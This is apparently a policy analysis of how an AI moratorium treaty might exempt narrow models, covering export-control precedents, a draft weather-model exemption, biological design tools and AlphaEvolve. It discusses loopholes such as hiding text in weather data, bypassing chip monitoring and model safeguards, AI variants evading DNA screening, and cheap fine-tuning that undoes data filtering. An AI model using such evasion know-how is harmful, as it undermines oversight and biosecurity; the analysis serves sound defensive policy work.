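Wassenaar members still revise their export control list to reflect technological change and market trends, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The computer limit has needed repeated revision, and under the new formula it rose almost 39-fold, from 0.75 to 29 weighted teraflops. Agreed changes could take more than a year to reach US law.

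| Change agreed at Wassenaar | Agreed | US step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New formula for computers | December 2005 | Rule published in April 2006 | 4 months |
| Higher limit for computers | December 2009 | Report to Congress in February 2011 | 14 months |
| General update of the list | December 2017 | Rule published in October 2018 | 10 months |
| General update, including a licence exception for computers | December 2021 | Final part published in February 2023 | 14 months |

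The 2009 change shows why agreement among governments is not always enough to lift a control. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* explains that US law also required a presidential report to Congress. In the meantime, American manufacturers could still need licences for computers that Wassenaar members had already agreed to release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) and its later rule involved no such large change of formula, but they still took most of a year or longer.

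The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented some of the 2021 changes faster, adding four new technologies to its controls in August 2022, about six months before it finished the rest. That order is understandable, but scientists could wait a long time for new exemptions if officials gave new restrictions priority.

Delays in updating limits would do more harm under a moratorium than under export controls, because a laboratory that exceeds an outdated limit might have to stop work, while a computer maker can apply for a licence. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest protein and DNA language models grew 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, developers would want about 4.6 times as much compute by the end of a 14-month delay.

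AI also creates a problem that the computer entry did not have. Members could raise the limit for ordinary computers as hardware improved, but an AI treaty might need to lower its general limit as algorithms improve while raising its limit for weather models. Governments would have to agree on both changes, and those with an advantage in general AI might resist lowering the general limit.

### Two US attempts to put AI on the list

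In January 2020, the United States controlled one narrow use of AI: software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. To fall under the entry, the software had to be specially designed for this purpose and do all of the following:

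1. Let a user pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface.
2. Adjust the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train a deep convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition, to find the object.
4. Use the trained network to identify objects by matching their rotational patterns.

The entry is easy to apply because each feature is visible in the software. But a company could easily avoid it by leaving out the graphical interface or training a transformer instead of a convolutional network. A general-purpose model that can find tanks in satellite images would also fall outside the definition, because nobody specially designed it for that task.

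This much detail in an exemption would leave fewer loopholes but become outdated as designs change. An exemption for medical image classifiers limited to convolutional networks would exclude a harmless classifier with a newer design. Drafters should specify the data and outputs, and leave out the network's design where they can.

The bureau placed the software in a temporary class, 0Y521, which lasts a year unless officials extend it. The United States planned to propose the control to Wassenaar in the meantime. Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) reports an extension to January 2022. An expiry date is useful for an exemption too, as long as a lapse does not stop a training run halfway through.

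The second attempt, in January 2025, covered the weights of the largest models. Exporters would have needed a licence to send weights trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country, and officials would have refused applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

The control's notes exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, and any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this limit could therefore rise as developers published stronger models. To keep the rule predictable, the bureau specified that better algorithms should not lower the limit.

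People could also train a published model further without losing the exemption. The allowance was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the floating limit, whichever was higher. If matching the best published model took 4 × 10^26 operations, the allowance would be 10^26.

These releases suited an export control, because requiring a licence for weights that anyone can download achieves little. A moratorium could not use them, because it aims to stop anyone from making huge models, and a developer who published one would raise the limit for everybody else. The 25% allowance in that example would also be a hundred times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold.

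A rule on synthetic data would transfer better to a moratorium. If unpublished models generated the data for more than 10% of a model's training, the compute used to train the largest of those models counted towards the trained model's total. Under such a rule, much of Gemini's training compute might count towards the total for a small prover like AlphaProof, which trained on problems translated by a Gemini-based model. That could be too strict for AlphaProof, but it would stop a developer from using a large general model to train a supposedly small and specialised one.

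Exporters never had to comply with the 2025 rule, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would rescind it, before the main compliance date of 15 May, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. So the entry shows how officials would define a large model, but not how well the definition would have worked.

### The directive against Anthropic's models

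On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Officials worried about reports that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department controlled the models by name, without setting a compute limit or listing capabilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk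 of military-intelligence use.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The Harvard Law Review notes that the military-intelligence rule concerns users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, but Mayer Brown points to three earlier advisory opinions in which the bureau held that remote access to software was not an export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), such letters are a familiar tool, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

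On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models (Mondaq, 2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the controls after 18 days.

Naming a model is quick and unambiguous, but other developers could not tell from the letter whether their own models might be next. Mayer Brown suggests that the government could publish technical parameters in the temporary class that once held the satellite-image software. A laboratory planning an exempt weather model would also need to know the criteria before buying chips.

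### A draft entry for weather models

An entry built with these techniques might read:

> A training run for a weather model is exempt from the limits on training compute if the run meets all of these conditions:
>
> 1. The run starts from random weights or from a model that already meets this entry.
> 2. All training data match records in the weather and climate archives listed in the annex.
> 3. The model takes in and produces only listed physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure, each at a stated place and time.
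> 4. The run uses no more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including all earlier training of the same weights.
> 5. The developer gives inspectors access to the code, data and weights.
>
> Release note: Condition 3 allows labels for weather stations, dates and units if they come from a fixed list of at most 10,000.

The compute limit is five times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold, which leaves room for the hypothetical weather model whose finer grid raised its training compute to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit is a guess, and weather services would have to say how much compute they need.

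Suppose a developer wants to train a general language model under this entry. Starting from an existing language model and adding weather data would break condition 1. Training on web text would break condition 2.

The developer might instead disguise text as weather data. A snapshot of a grid with a million points and 100 quantities at each point has 100 million values, so it could hold 100 million characters if each value stood for one. But the altered values would not match the archive, so inspectors could find them by comparing files, without needing to recognise the code.

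A government that runs a listed archive could plant the disguised text there. Inspectors could look for this because real weather follows physical laws. Neighbouring places usually have similar temperatures, and a storm does not cross an ocean in an hour. Text encoded in the obvious way would look like noise. A clever encoding might hide small amounts of text in the last digits of real readings, so the annex should also fix how precisely the archive records each quantity.

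The release note is the weakest part. Ten thousand labels are enough for a useful English vocabulary, and the note allows the model to produce labels as well as read them. A developer could train honestly on weather data and still have an output layer ready for words. Drafters could fix this by allowing labels only as inputs, and only in the combinations found in the archive. This would not hamper forecasters, because the program around the model can add station names to the results.

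A developer could also train a genuine weather model and convert it later. The entry should therefore end the exemption, and apply the ordinary limits, if the model is trained on any other data. This rule could be enforced against a developer who kept the weights under inspection, but not against someone who downloaded a published copy and trained it in secret.

Even the corrected entry would exclude some harmless models. A company could not use its own sensor readings until officials added them to an archive, and a model that wrote forecasts in plain English would fail condition 3. The company could apply for an amendment or use a separate program to write the forecasts. These restrictions seem acceptable for runs above 10^24 FLOP, but an entry for medicine would be much harder to draft because medical models use private records and produce written reports.

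### Banning by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention instead bans toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine. Its three schedules of named chemicals determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. A chemical missing from the schedules is still illegal as a weapon. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the treaty already banned using it as a weapon. Member states added Novichok agents to the strictest schedule the following year.

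A general rule that withheld every exemption from models with broad ability would remove much of the pressure to keep an AI treaty's list of exemptions complete, because developers could not use such models to exploit a gap in it. The listed exemptions would give scientists a quick route to approval. Scientists would lose some certainty, though, because officials could refuse a training run that met an exemption's wording but defeated its purpose.

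Purpose is a less reliable basis for banning dangerous AI than for banning chemical weapons, because a developer might create superintelligence by accident, whereas chemists rarely make nerve agents that way.

The convention partly guards against false claims about purpose by requiring that the types and quantities of chemicals be consistent with the permitted purpose. An AI treaty could apply the same test to compute. If a developer requested 10^25 FLOP for an X-ray classifier that would ordinarily need 10^19, inspectors could ask why the job required a million times as much.

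## How dangerous are biological design tools?

A weather model that met the draft entry would be harmless, but a model trained only on proteins or DNA might help someone make a weapon. Biological design tools, such as AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2, are models trained on biological data to predict or propose proteins, genomes or other biological structures. How dangerous they are is hard to establish because nobody can responsibly run the most informative experiments. The evidence comes from computer tests, work with harmless viruses and stand-in proteins, and expert judgement.

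### What the tools do

The protein model ESM-2 was trained to predict hidden amino acids in known proteins. It can also help assess mutations. If it gives the new amino acid a much lower probability than the original, the mutation probably damages the protein. Other tools propose a sequence that should fold into a shape chosen by a biologist. Genome models such as Evo 2 work on DNA, so they can propose several genes together.

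Biologists use these tools to look for drugs, vaccines and better enzymes. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, cites a 2025 model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which pointed to a possible therapy.

A biological design tool only proposes a sequence. Biologists then have to build the molecule, test it, and use the results to improve the next design. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, concludes that the tools help most with generating ideas and designs. They reduce the number of candidates worth testing, but someone still has to do the laboratory work, whether the product is a medicine or a toxin.

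### A higher ceiling or wider access

Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes the risks of biological design tools from those of chatbots. A chatbot could make existing knowledge available to more people, including some who would otherwise fail to make a biological weapon. A design tool could help an expert make an agent worse than any that exists. Together, the two could enable more people to make such agents.

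A moratorium on general-purpose models could leave the danger from biological design tools largely unchanged, partly because these tools are probably more useful to skilled teams than to beginners. A beginner gains little from a list of promising protein sequences, because he can't make the proteins or tell which ones work. A skilled team can do both but may lack good designs.

The line between language models and biological design tools is less clear than it was in 2023. NatureLM, for example, takes requests in ordinary language and generates molecules or DNA sequences. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) warns that connecting design tools to general-purpose AI could lower the barriers to misuse. Sandbrink's distinction still helps in assessing what risk a design tool adds by itself.

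### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, and many of these companies screen orders for sequences from dangerous proteins and pathogens. Screening software has traditionally looked for resemblance to known sequences. A design tool can generate a protein whose predicted shape is similar to a dangerous protein's but whose sequence is different, so the software might miss it.

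Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested on computers whether AI-designed variants of known dangerous proteins could evade screening. They generated more than 75,000 variants and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands got through.

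The researchers then worked with DNA synthesis companies to repair the software. The trade outlet GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial, the updated systems caught about 97% of the sequences rated most dangerous. The remaining 3% is a share of those sequences, not of all 75,000 variants.

The study shows that a design tool can weaken a safeguard and that the safeguard's operators can respond quickly once they know. The team never made the redesigned proteins, and a protein can have the right predicted shape and still do nothing, so the study does not establish that they would have harmed anyone.

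In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested in the laboratory whether AI tools can rewrite a protein so that it still works but escapes screening. They used safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The tools produced variants with predicted structures similar to the original, but these did not necessarily keep its activity. Ikonomova and colleagues conclude that current tools cannot reliably produce a variant that both works and escapes screening.

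The word "reliably" allows for occasional successes, and an attacker might need only one. Finding it would require testing, which Ikonomova and colleagues say takes considerable time, skill and resources. The result is therefore fairly reassuring about amateurs but less so about a well-equipped laboratory.

One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre points out that companies already screen for known proteins of concern, and says the challenge will be to predict which newly invented proteins are dangerous.

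### Viruses that infect bacteria

Toxins don't multiply, and the National Academies expect any harm from redesigned toxins to stay local. Viruses are more worrying because they can spread. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, *Science*, August 2026) reports the first complete viral genomes designed by a genome model. The researchers used a template called ΦX174, which is a bacteriophage, or phage, a virus that infects bacteria. It has only 11 genes, and scientists have studied it for almost a century.

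The New York Times (2026) reports that the Evo model, after further training on the genomes of ΦX174 and about 15,000 of its relatives, generated some 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers picked 285 to make and test in bacteria, and 16 of these produced working viruses, a success rate of about 6%. Some multiplied faster than ΦX174. The viruses all infect only bacteria, so none is a threat to people.

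This is much stronger evidence than a computer prediction. McCarty notes in *AI-Designed Phages* that Evo 2's earlier designs for a yeast chromosome and some small bacterial genomes existed only on a computer. He adds that a single protein is self-contained, whereas even a simple genome needs multiple genes. In the phage designs, all of those genes had to work together. One of the new phages used an evolutionarily distant DNA-packaging protein.

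The novelty of the viruses is debatable. Oliver Crook, an Oxford protein chemist who did not take part, told The New York Times that they were more than "sickly versions" of existing viruses, but that they were very similar to natural species and relied on the same biology. He said more experiments were needed to show whether the method succeeds as often with other groups of viruses.

The experiment also had unusually favourable conditions. The genome was short, the template was well understood, and designs could be tested quickly and harmlessly on bacteria. Someone designing a human virus would have no equally quick and harmless way to test whether it spread between people.

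### What the tools have not designed

The National Academies examined three tasks of increasing difficulty and found that biological design tools could already do the first, redesigning simple molecules such as toxins. The tools might predict some specific features related to how much harm an existing pathogen does, but with serious limitations. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data set that could train one to do so.

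The phage result weakens the last of these findings. King and colleagues used a template, so their work was arguably not "from scratch", but they did obtain complete viruses that replicate. The National Academies had said that models that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" would be a reason for a new assessment of weapons risk. A 6% success rate may not count as predictable, but it is close enough to justify the assessment, because the effort would be small compared with the harm of underestimating the risk.

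The finding about epidemics holds up better. To design a virus that spreads among people, a model would have to predict how the virus's genes affect transmission and disease. Each of these traits usually depends on several genes and on the host's biology. The National Academies also point out that small changes can have unpredictable effects as a virus evolves, and that most mutations in an RNA virus are likely to affect its fitness.

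Models learn such relationships from examples, and few examples exist. AlphaFold could learn from the archive of measured protein structures because structure was what it had to predict. For viruses, scientists have many sequences but few measurements of what each one does. By late 2024, an international database held more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers had measured relevant traits for only a small fraction of them.

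Even good data may not be enough for a model to design working viruses reliably. Gene therapists use harmless viruses that cannot replicate to carry genes into cells, and they have relatively large data sets linking the viruses' sequences to the cells they enter. Yet they still can't rely on a model's first design for a virus that enters a chosen type of cell, so they generate many candidates and narrow them down through rounds of testing.

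The sceptics' other main argument is that AI-generated designs still require laboratory work. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress updated in November, repeats that someone must make and evaluate a design to learn whether it has any value beyond the prediction. It also says that such designs may not be viable or dangerous.

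This argument is strongest against the fear that design tools will let novices make bioweapons. It is weaker against the fear that the tools will help experts make more dangerous ones, because experts already have the skills and may have the laboratory. Automated laboratories could also reduce the skilled work required, although the National Academies treat this as a future development. The shortage of data limits experts too, so it is the better reason to doubt that current tools could produce an epidemic.

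The table separates what researchers have demonstrated from what they have only predicted.

| Ability | Where researchers have shown it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign a dangerous protein so that screening misses it | In a computer | Thousands of variants got through before the repair |
| Redesign a protein so that it escapes screening and still works | In a laboratory, with safe proteins | Not reliable |
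| Write the genome of a working phage | In a laboratory, with harmless viruses | 16 of 285 worked |
| Write a bacterial genome or yeast chromosome | In a computer | Evo 2's developers did not test the designs in cells |
| Make a known pathogen more harmful | Not shown | Tools may predict some relevant features |
| Design a virus that could cause an epidemic | Not shown | Suitable training data appear to be lacking |

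### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers have tried to prevent misuse by removing dangerous material from their models' training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect people, along with similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi. This weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI model* reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when researchers asked it for the genomes of such viruses. The developers of ESM3 likewise excluded many viral proteins from its open version.

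Exclusion hinders vaccine researchers, who also need models that work well on human viruses. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security still called the Evo team's precaution "quite commendable", and told The New York Times that developers get no guidance on what they should do.

Until recently, nobody had measured how well the exclusion holds up when someone retrains a biological model. There is no version of Evo 2 trained on the same data with the viruses left in, so nobody could tell when retraining had restored everything the exclusion took away. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained pairs of models of ESM-2's design, one with viral proteins and one without, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

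Removing the viral proteins made the models clearly worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM3's developers had already found the same pattern when they tested their open model on mutations. The effect was greatest for proteins from viruses that infect people, and it grew with the size of the model. Excluding data therefore works moderately well as a way to shape what a model can do.

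Excluding data from training is not a lasting safeguard if someone else can retrain the model. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was only about $80 of computing time even for the largest models. This fine-tuning takes a few hundred times less compute than the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so nobody would need permission to do it.

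The result is worrying for open models, because anyone can download their weights. A developer who keeps the weights private has more control over how the model is used. For example, Google DeepMind's public server for AlphaFold 3 refuses predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral genomes. This safeguard works only as long as outsiders have no copy of the model.

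Maiwald and colleagues measured prediction, which is very different from making a virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, warns that models can solve some biological benchmarks using simple features such as sequence length, so high scores may exaggerate what they can do. Low scores don't prove that a dangerous ability is gone, either. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models still provides good evidence about the safeguard itself, because both took the same tests.

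### The RAND index

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index in 2025 to estimate how common risky biological tools are, which experiments on a few models cannot show. They identified 1,131 biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. The tools fell into eight categories by function, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties.

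RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of the 57 tools a "Red" rating, for high concern. Several of these could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber", meaning they needed a closer look case by case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

Almost a quarter of the 57 tools were rated Red, but these were the most advanced tools in their categories, so the same share cannot be assumed to hold for the other thousand or so. A Red rating is also a judgement about potential misuse, not a demonstration that anyone could cause harm with the tool.

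Zakaria reports that more than 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, were open source. The assessment considered each tool's maturity and availability as well as its capabilities. If openness raised a tool's score, the method explains some of this pattern. The pattern is still worrying, because tools can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

The index will need frequent updates. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and their developers worked in 24 countries. RAND is now building an observatory to assess new tools as they emerge.

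### Does harm track compute, data or function?

Training compute is the worst guide of the three. Zakaria notes that developers can build many design tools with modest computing resources and open data. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the British research organisation GovAI, says it is an open question how well compute predicts the risk of such tools, and expresses doubt that compute thresholds would identify the most dangerous ones.

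Training compute does not reliably indicate what a biological model can do with human viruses. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest models, with 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow without approval. The version trained on data that included viral proteins can make useful predictions about human viruses. Evo 2 took almost 400 times as much compute and would be illegal without an exemption, although it returns random DNA when prompted for a human virus.

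Compute still matters for models with the same data and design. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened with size because the larger models benefited more from viral data. A bigger model trained on the right data will probably be better at both beneficial and harmful tasks, but officials can't tell from its size what those tasks are.

Training data has the strongest evidence of a causal link to a model's capabilities. When Maiwald and colleagues removed one kind of data without changing a model's design or size, the corresponding ability declined. For this reason, the National Academies recommend watching new data sets as an early sign of new capabilities. But the original training data are a poor guide to what a published model can do, because someone can change its abilities within a week by spending $80 on further training.

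The share of dangerous data in a training set can also be a misleading measure of risk. Protein Set Transformer's developers judged it low-risk partly because only 0.2% of its training viruses infect people. That probably limits what the model learned about those viruses, but a small share of a large data set can still contain many examples, and others could add more. Their second reason was that the model represents nothing smaller than a whole protein, which limits what the model can do and would not be easy to change by fine-tuning.

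The kind of harm a biological design tool could do depends on its function. A tool that redesigns single proteins might help someone make a toxin, whose effects would probably stay local. A tool that could design a replicating virus and predict how it spreads would pose a much larger risk. Labels such as "protein engineering" are too broad to separate safe tools from dangerous ones, since half of the 57 tools RAND assessed needed no immediate action. Even a precisely defined function can have both harmful and beneficial uses, because vaccine developers also want to know which mutations evade immunity.

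How much harm a biological design tool could do depends most on what it does and which organisms and traits its data covers. Viral sequences are plentiful, so leaving them out of a model's training data delays a capable person very little. Measurements that link those sequences to transmission or disease are scarce, and a tool trained on a large new collection of them could be more dangerous than Evo 2 even if it were a tiny fraction of the size.

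## Which specialised systems should lose their exemption?

Withdrawing an exemption affects only models that need one. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, so refusing to exempt a small virus model would not stop it. A treaty would have to restrict that model directly, whatever its size. A successor to Evo 2 would need an exemption, so officials could stop it by refusing one. Whether to stop either model depends on the moratorium's purpose.

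### Superintelligence or catastrophe?

Scher and colleagues hold the narrower view. They want a halt mainly because misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, could take over. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI, even for new biological weapons, but might never recover from superintelligence. On this view, a dangerous genome model is a matter for biosecurity law.

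The best argument for keeping the treaty's aim narrow is practical. The United States and China must both agree to it, and each extra hazard gives them something else to disagree about. The treaty's inspectors would also be poorly placed to deal with these hazards, because they watch large clusters of chips and a dangerous biology model may need only a few chips. Policing every small model would mean monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

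Sanders and Casar take the wider view, and their bill would ban both superintelligence and AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. PauseAI would also bar the release of any model with dangerous capabilities. Supporters of this view can argue that the case for a halt rests on avoiding losses too large to risk, and that a pandemic could be one of them. It would be odd to give up better general models for that reason while signing a treaty that expressly permits a tool for designing pandemic viruses. A halt could also push money and researchers into whatever fields stay legal.

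Much of this dispute depends on whether the "other law" exists. Treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons, but few rules cover the models that might help design them. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) cites a warning that developers often release new biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments" of the kind that other life-science research requires. People who want to leave biological models to biosecurity law should therefore also want governments to write rules for those models.

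The two sides are closer than they appear. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to reduce misuse too, and suggest that governments might demand strong controls on misuse before lifting the halt. A treaty could keep its narrow aim and state that an exemption from its limits does not override any other safety rule.

### Chemistry, software flaws and surveillance

Chemistry models have been a known worry since 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company described a computer experiment in which they made a model that normally avoids toxic molecules search for them instead. Within hours it had proposed thousands of candidates, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Chemistry models have since become easier to direct, and some, such as NatureLM, accept requests in plain language.

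Withdrawing exemptions from chemistry models would be a mistake. Drug developers need to predict toxicity in order to avoid it, so a rule against models that predict it would also remove a safety check from medicine. Someone who used a model to find a toxic compound would still have to make it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already bans making toxic chemicals for use as weapons. Toxic chemicals also can't spread from person to person as a virus can.

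Tools that find software flaws help both attackers and the defenders who repair the flaws. Scher and colleagues worry about the period before defenders catch up. But the models that prompted the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic were general-purpose, so a moratorium would cover them anyway. A large specialised flaw-finder would have to learn from computer code, so a treaty that left code off its lists of permitted data and outputs would not exempt it.

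AI tools that specialise in finding security holes in chip monitoring deserve more attention from treaty drafters. Scher and colleagues hope that inspectors will eventually monitor chips remotely, but say that today's technology probably has security holes that would let owners bypass the monitoring. A tool that finds these holes could help someone train a prohibited model undetected, so it would threaten the treaty even on the narrower view of the treaty's purpose.

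Surveillance and targeting systems raise a different problem, because the governments that would sign the treaty are among their main users. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance among the ways AI could concentrate power. Yet their draft allows less intrusive monitoring of military and intelligence data centres, partly to make the agreement acceptable. A clause against targeting systems would require armed forces and intelligence agencies to reveal the work they most want to hide. Human rights law and the laws of war are better suited to setting such limits, unless one thinks AI-assisted repression is itself the catastrophe a moratorium should prevent.

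### Narrow AI that speeds up AI

Systems that speed up AI development matter most to a moratorium's own aim. A nerve agent designed by AI would be terrible but would leave the halt on general AI in place, whereas a way to train general models with less compute would weaken it. If specialised tools sustained the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues cite, in three years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

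The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how Gemini language models propose changes to a computer program and automated evaluators run and score each new version. The best versions become the starting point for the next round. The method suits any problem where software can check the answer, which includes much of the engineering behind AI.

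The gains below are Google DeepMind's own figures, from that announcement and from *AlphaEvolve* (2026), its report on the system's first year.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources |
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
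| FlashAttention, a routine used in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |
| A large transformer at the payments company Klarna | Training speed doubled |
| Rules for what a computer keeps in fast memory | Two days' work instead of months |

The second row shows why a large gain on one component can be a small gain overall:

share of total time saved = routine's share of the time × (1 − 1/1.23)

The routine must have taken only about 5% of the training time for the total saving to be 1%, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than about 5%. At the average trend of threefold improvement a year, a 1% saving takes little more than three days. Klarna's result is far larger, but Google had presumably already tuned Gemini's training more thoroughly.

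Most of these gains also leave the treaty's compute limits intact, because the limits count operations and a faster routine performs the same operations in less time. But faster software makes small, hidden clusters more useful. No one may keep more than sixteen H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, these chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Software that brought them to full speed would cut that to about one year.

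An algorithm that needs fewer operations weakens limits on training compute. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969. That saves only 2%, and only in principle, but a method that let models learn as much from a third of the training would be a serious problem.

AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, specialised in matrix multiplication, which is the main arithmetic of AI training. It would still qualify for almost any exemption for narrow AI, because its purpose, data, outputs and abilities were all narrow.

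### What Article VIII restricts

The MIRI draft deals with such systems through its research rules. Article VIII names four kinds of restricted research:

- training methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites or otherwise avoid the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

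Scher and colleagues include the two clauses on chips because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide, and because new manufacturing methods could put chips beyond the inspectors' reach. The clauses apply whether or not the research makes any model more intelligent, so the one on chip design would cover work like AlphaEvolve's in 2025, when it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips. The clause on manufacturing might apply to Substrate, a semiconductor company that used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon.

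The clause on training methods has a higher threshold. A 1% saving is not a dramatic reduction, so a researcher could argue that each small improvement is legal. But a hundred successive 1% savings would cut the cost by 63%, so the draft's technical body would have to consider such improvements together.

Article VIII also encourages research on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and AlphaEvolve has been used for similar work. The software company Schrödinger used it to train models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. In a simulated electricity grid problem, AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Neither result obviously helps to train a general model. Klarna's result is harder to classify, because the company was improving a model for its own business, but the same technique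 might work on other transformers.

Another difficulty is that using AlphaEvolve involves no new training run. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which applies the same approach to a problem in mathematics, points out that the search runs entirely on models that have already been trained. A treaty that allows current models to stay in use would therefore allow AlphaEvolve too, and withdrawing a training exemption would not affect it. Only the research ban would restrict it, and to enforce that ban inspectors would have to find out what people were using the models for.

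Scher and colleagues admit that this is much harder than spotting a new training run. In August 2025, they judged that existing AI did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence substantially in this way. That judgement was reasonable given the early results, but it looks less so now that Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of chips. Google has sold access to AlphaEvolve through its cloud service since July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists microchip design and training large AI models among the problems it suits.

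Free alternatives exist too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of this kind and compares it with two others, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. It also discusses ThetaEvolve, which uses models with published weights and has equalled the best known results on some problems. Governments could require Google to refuse chip-design work, but they could not easily impose that restriction on software people have already downloaded.

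### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest rule would give biological models a lower compute limit. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report their security measures and test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order did not ban any training, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

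That figure was a reasonable threshold for requiring paperwork, but it would add little to the MIRI draft, which already requires approval above 10^22 FLOP. It would also miss small models trained on viral data, such as those Maiwald and colleagues built. A limit low enough to cover them would also cover many harmless protein models of the same size.

Governments could instead control the pathogen data used to train models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which classify data by what a model could learn from it.

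| Level | What a model could learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
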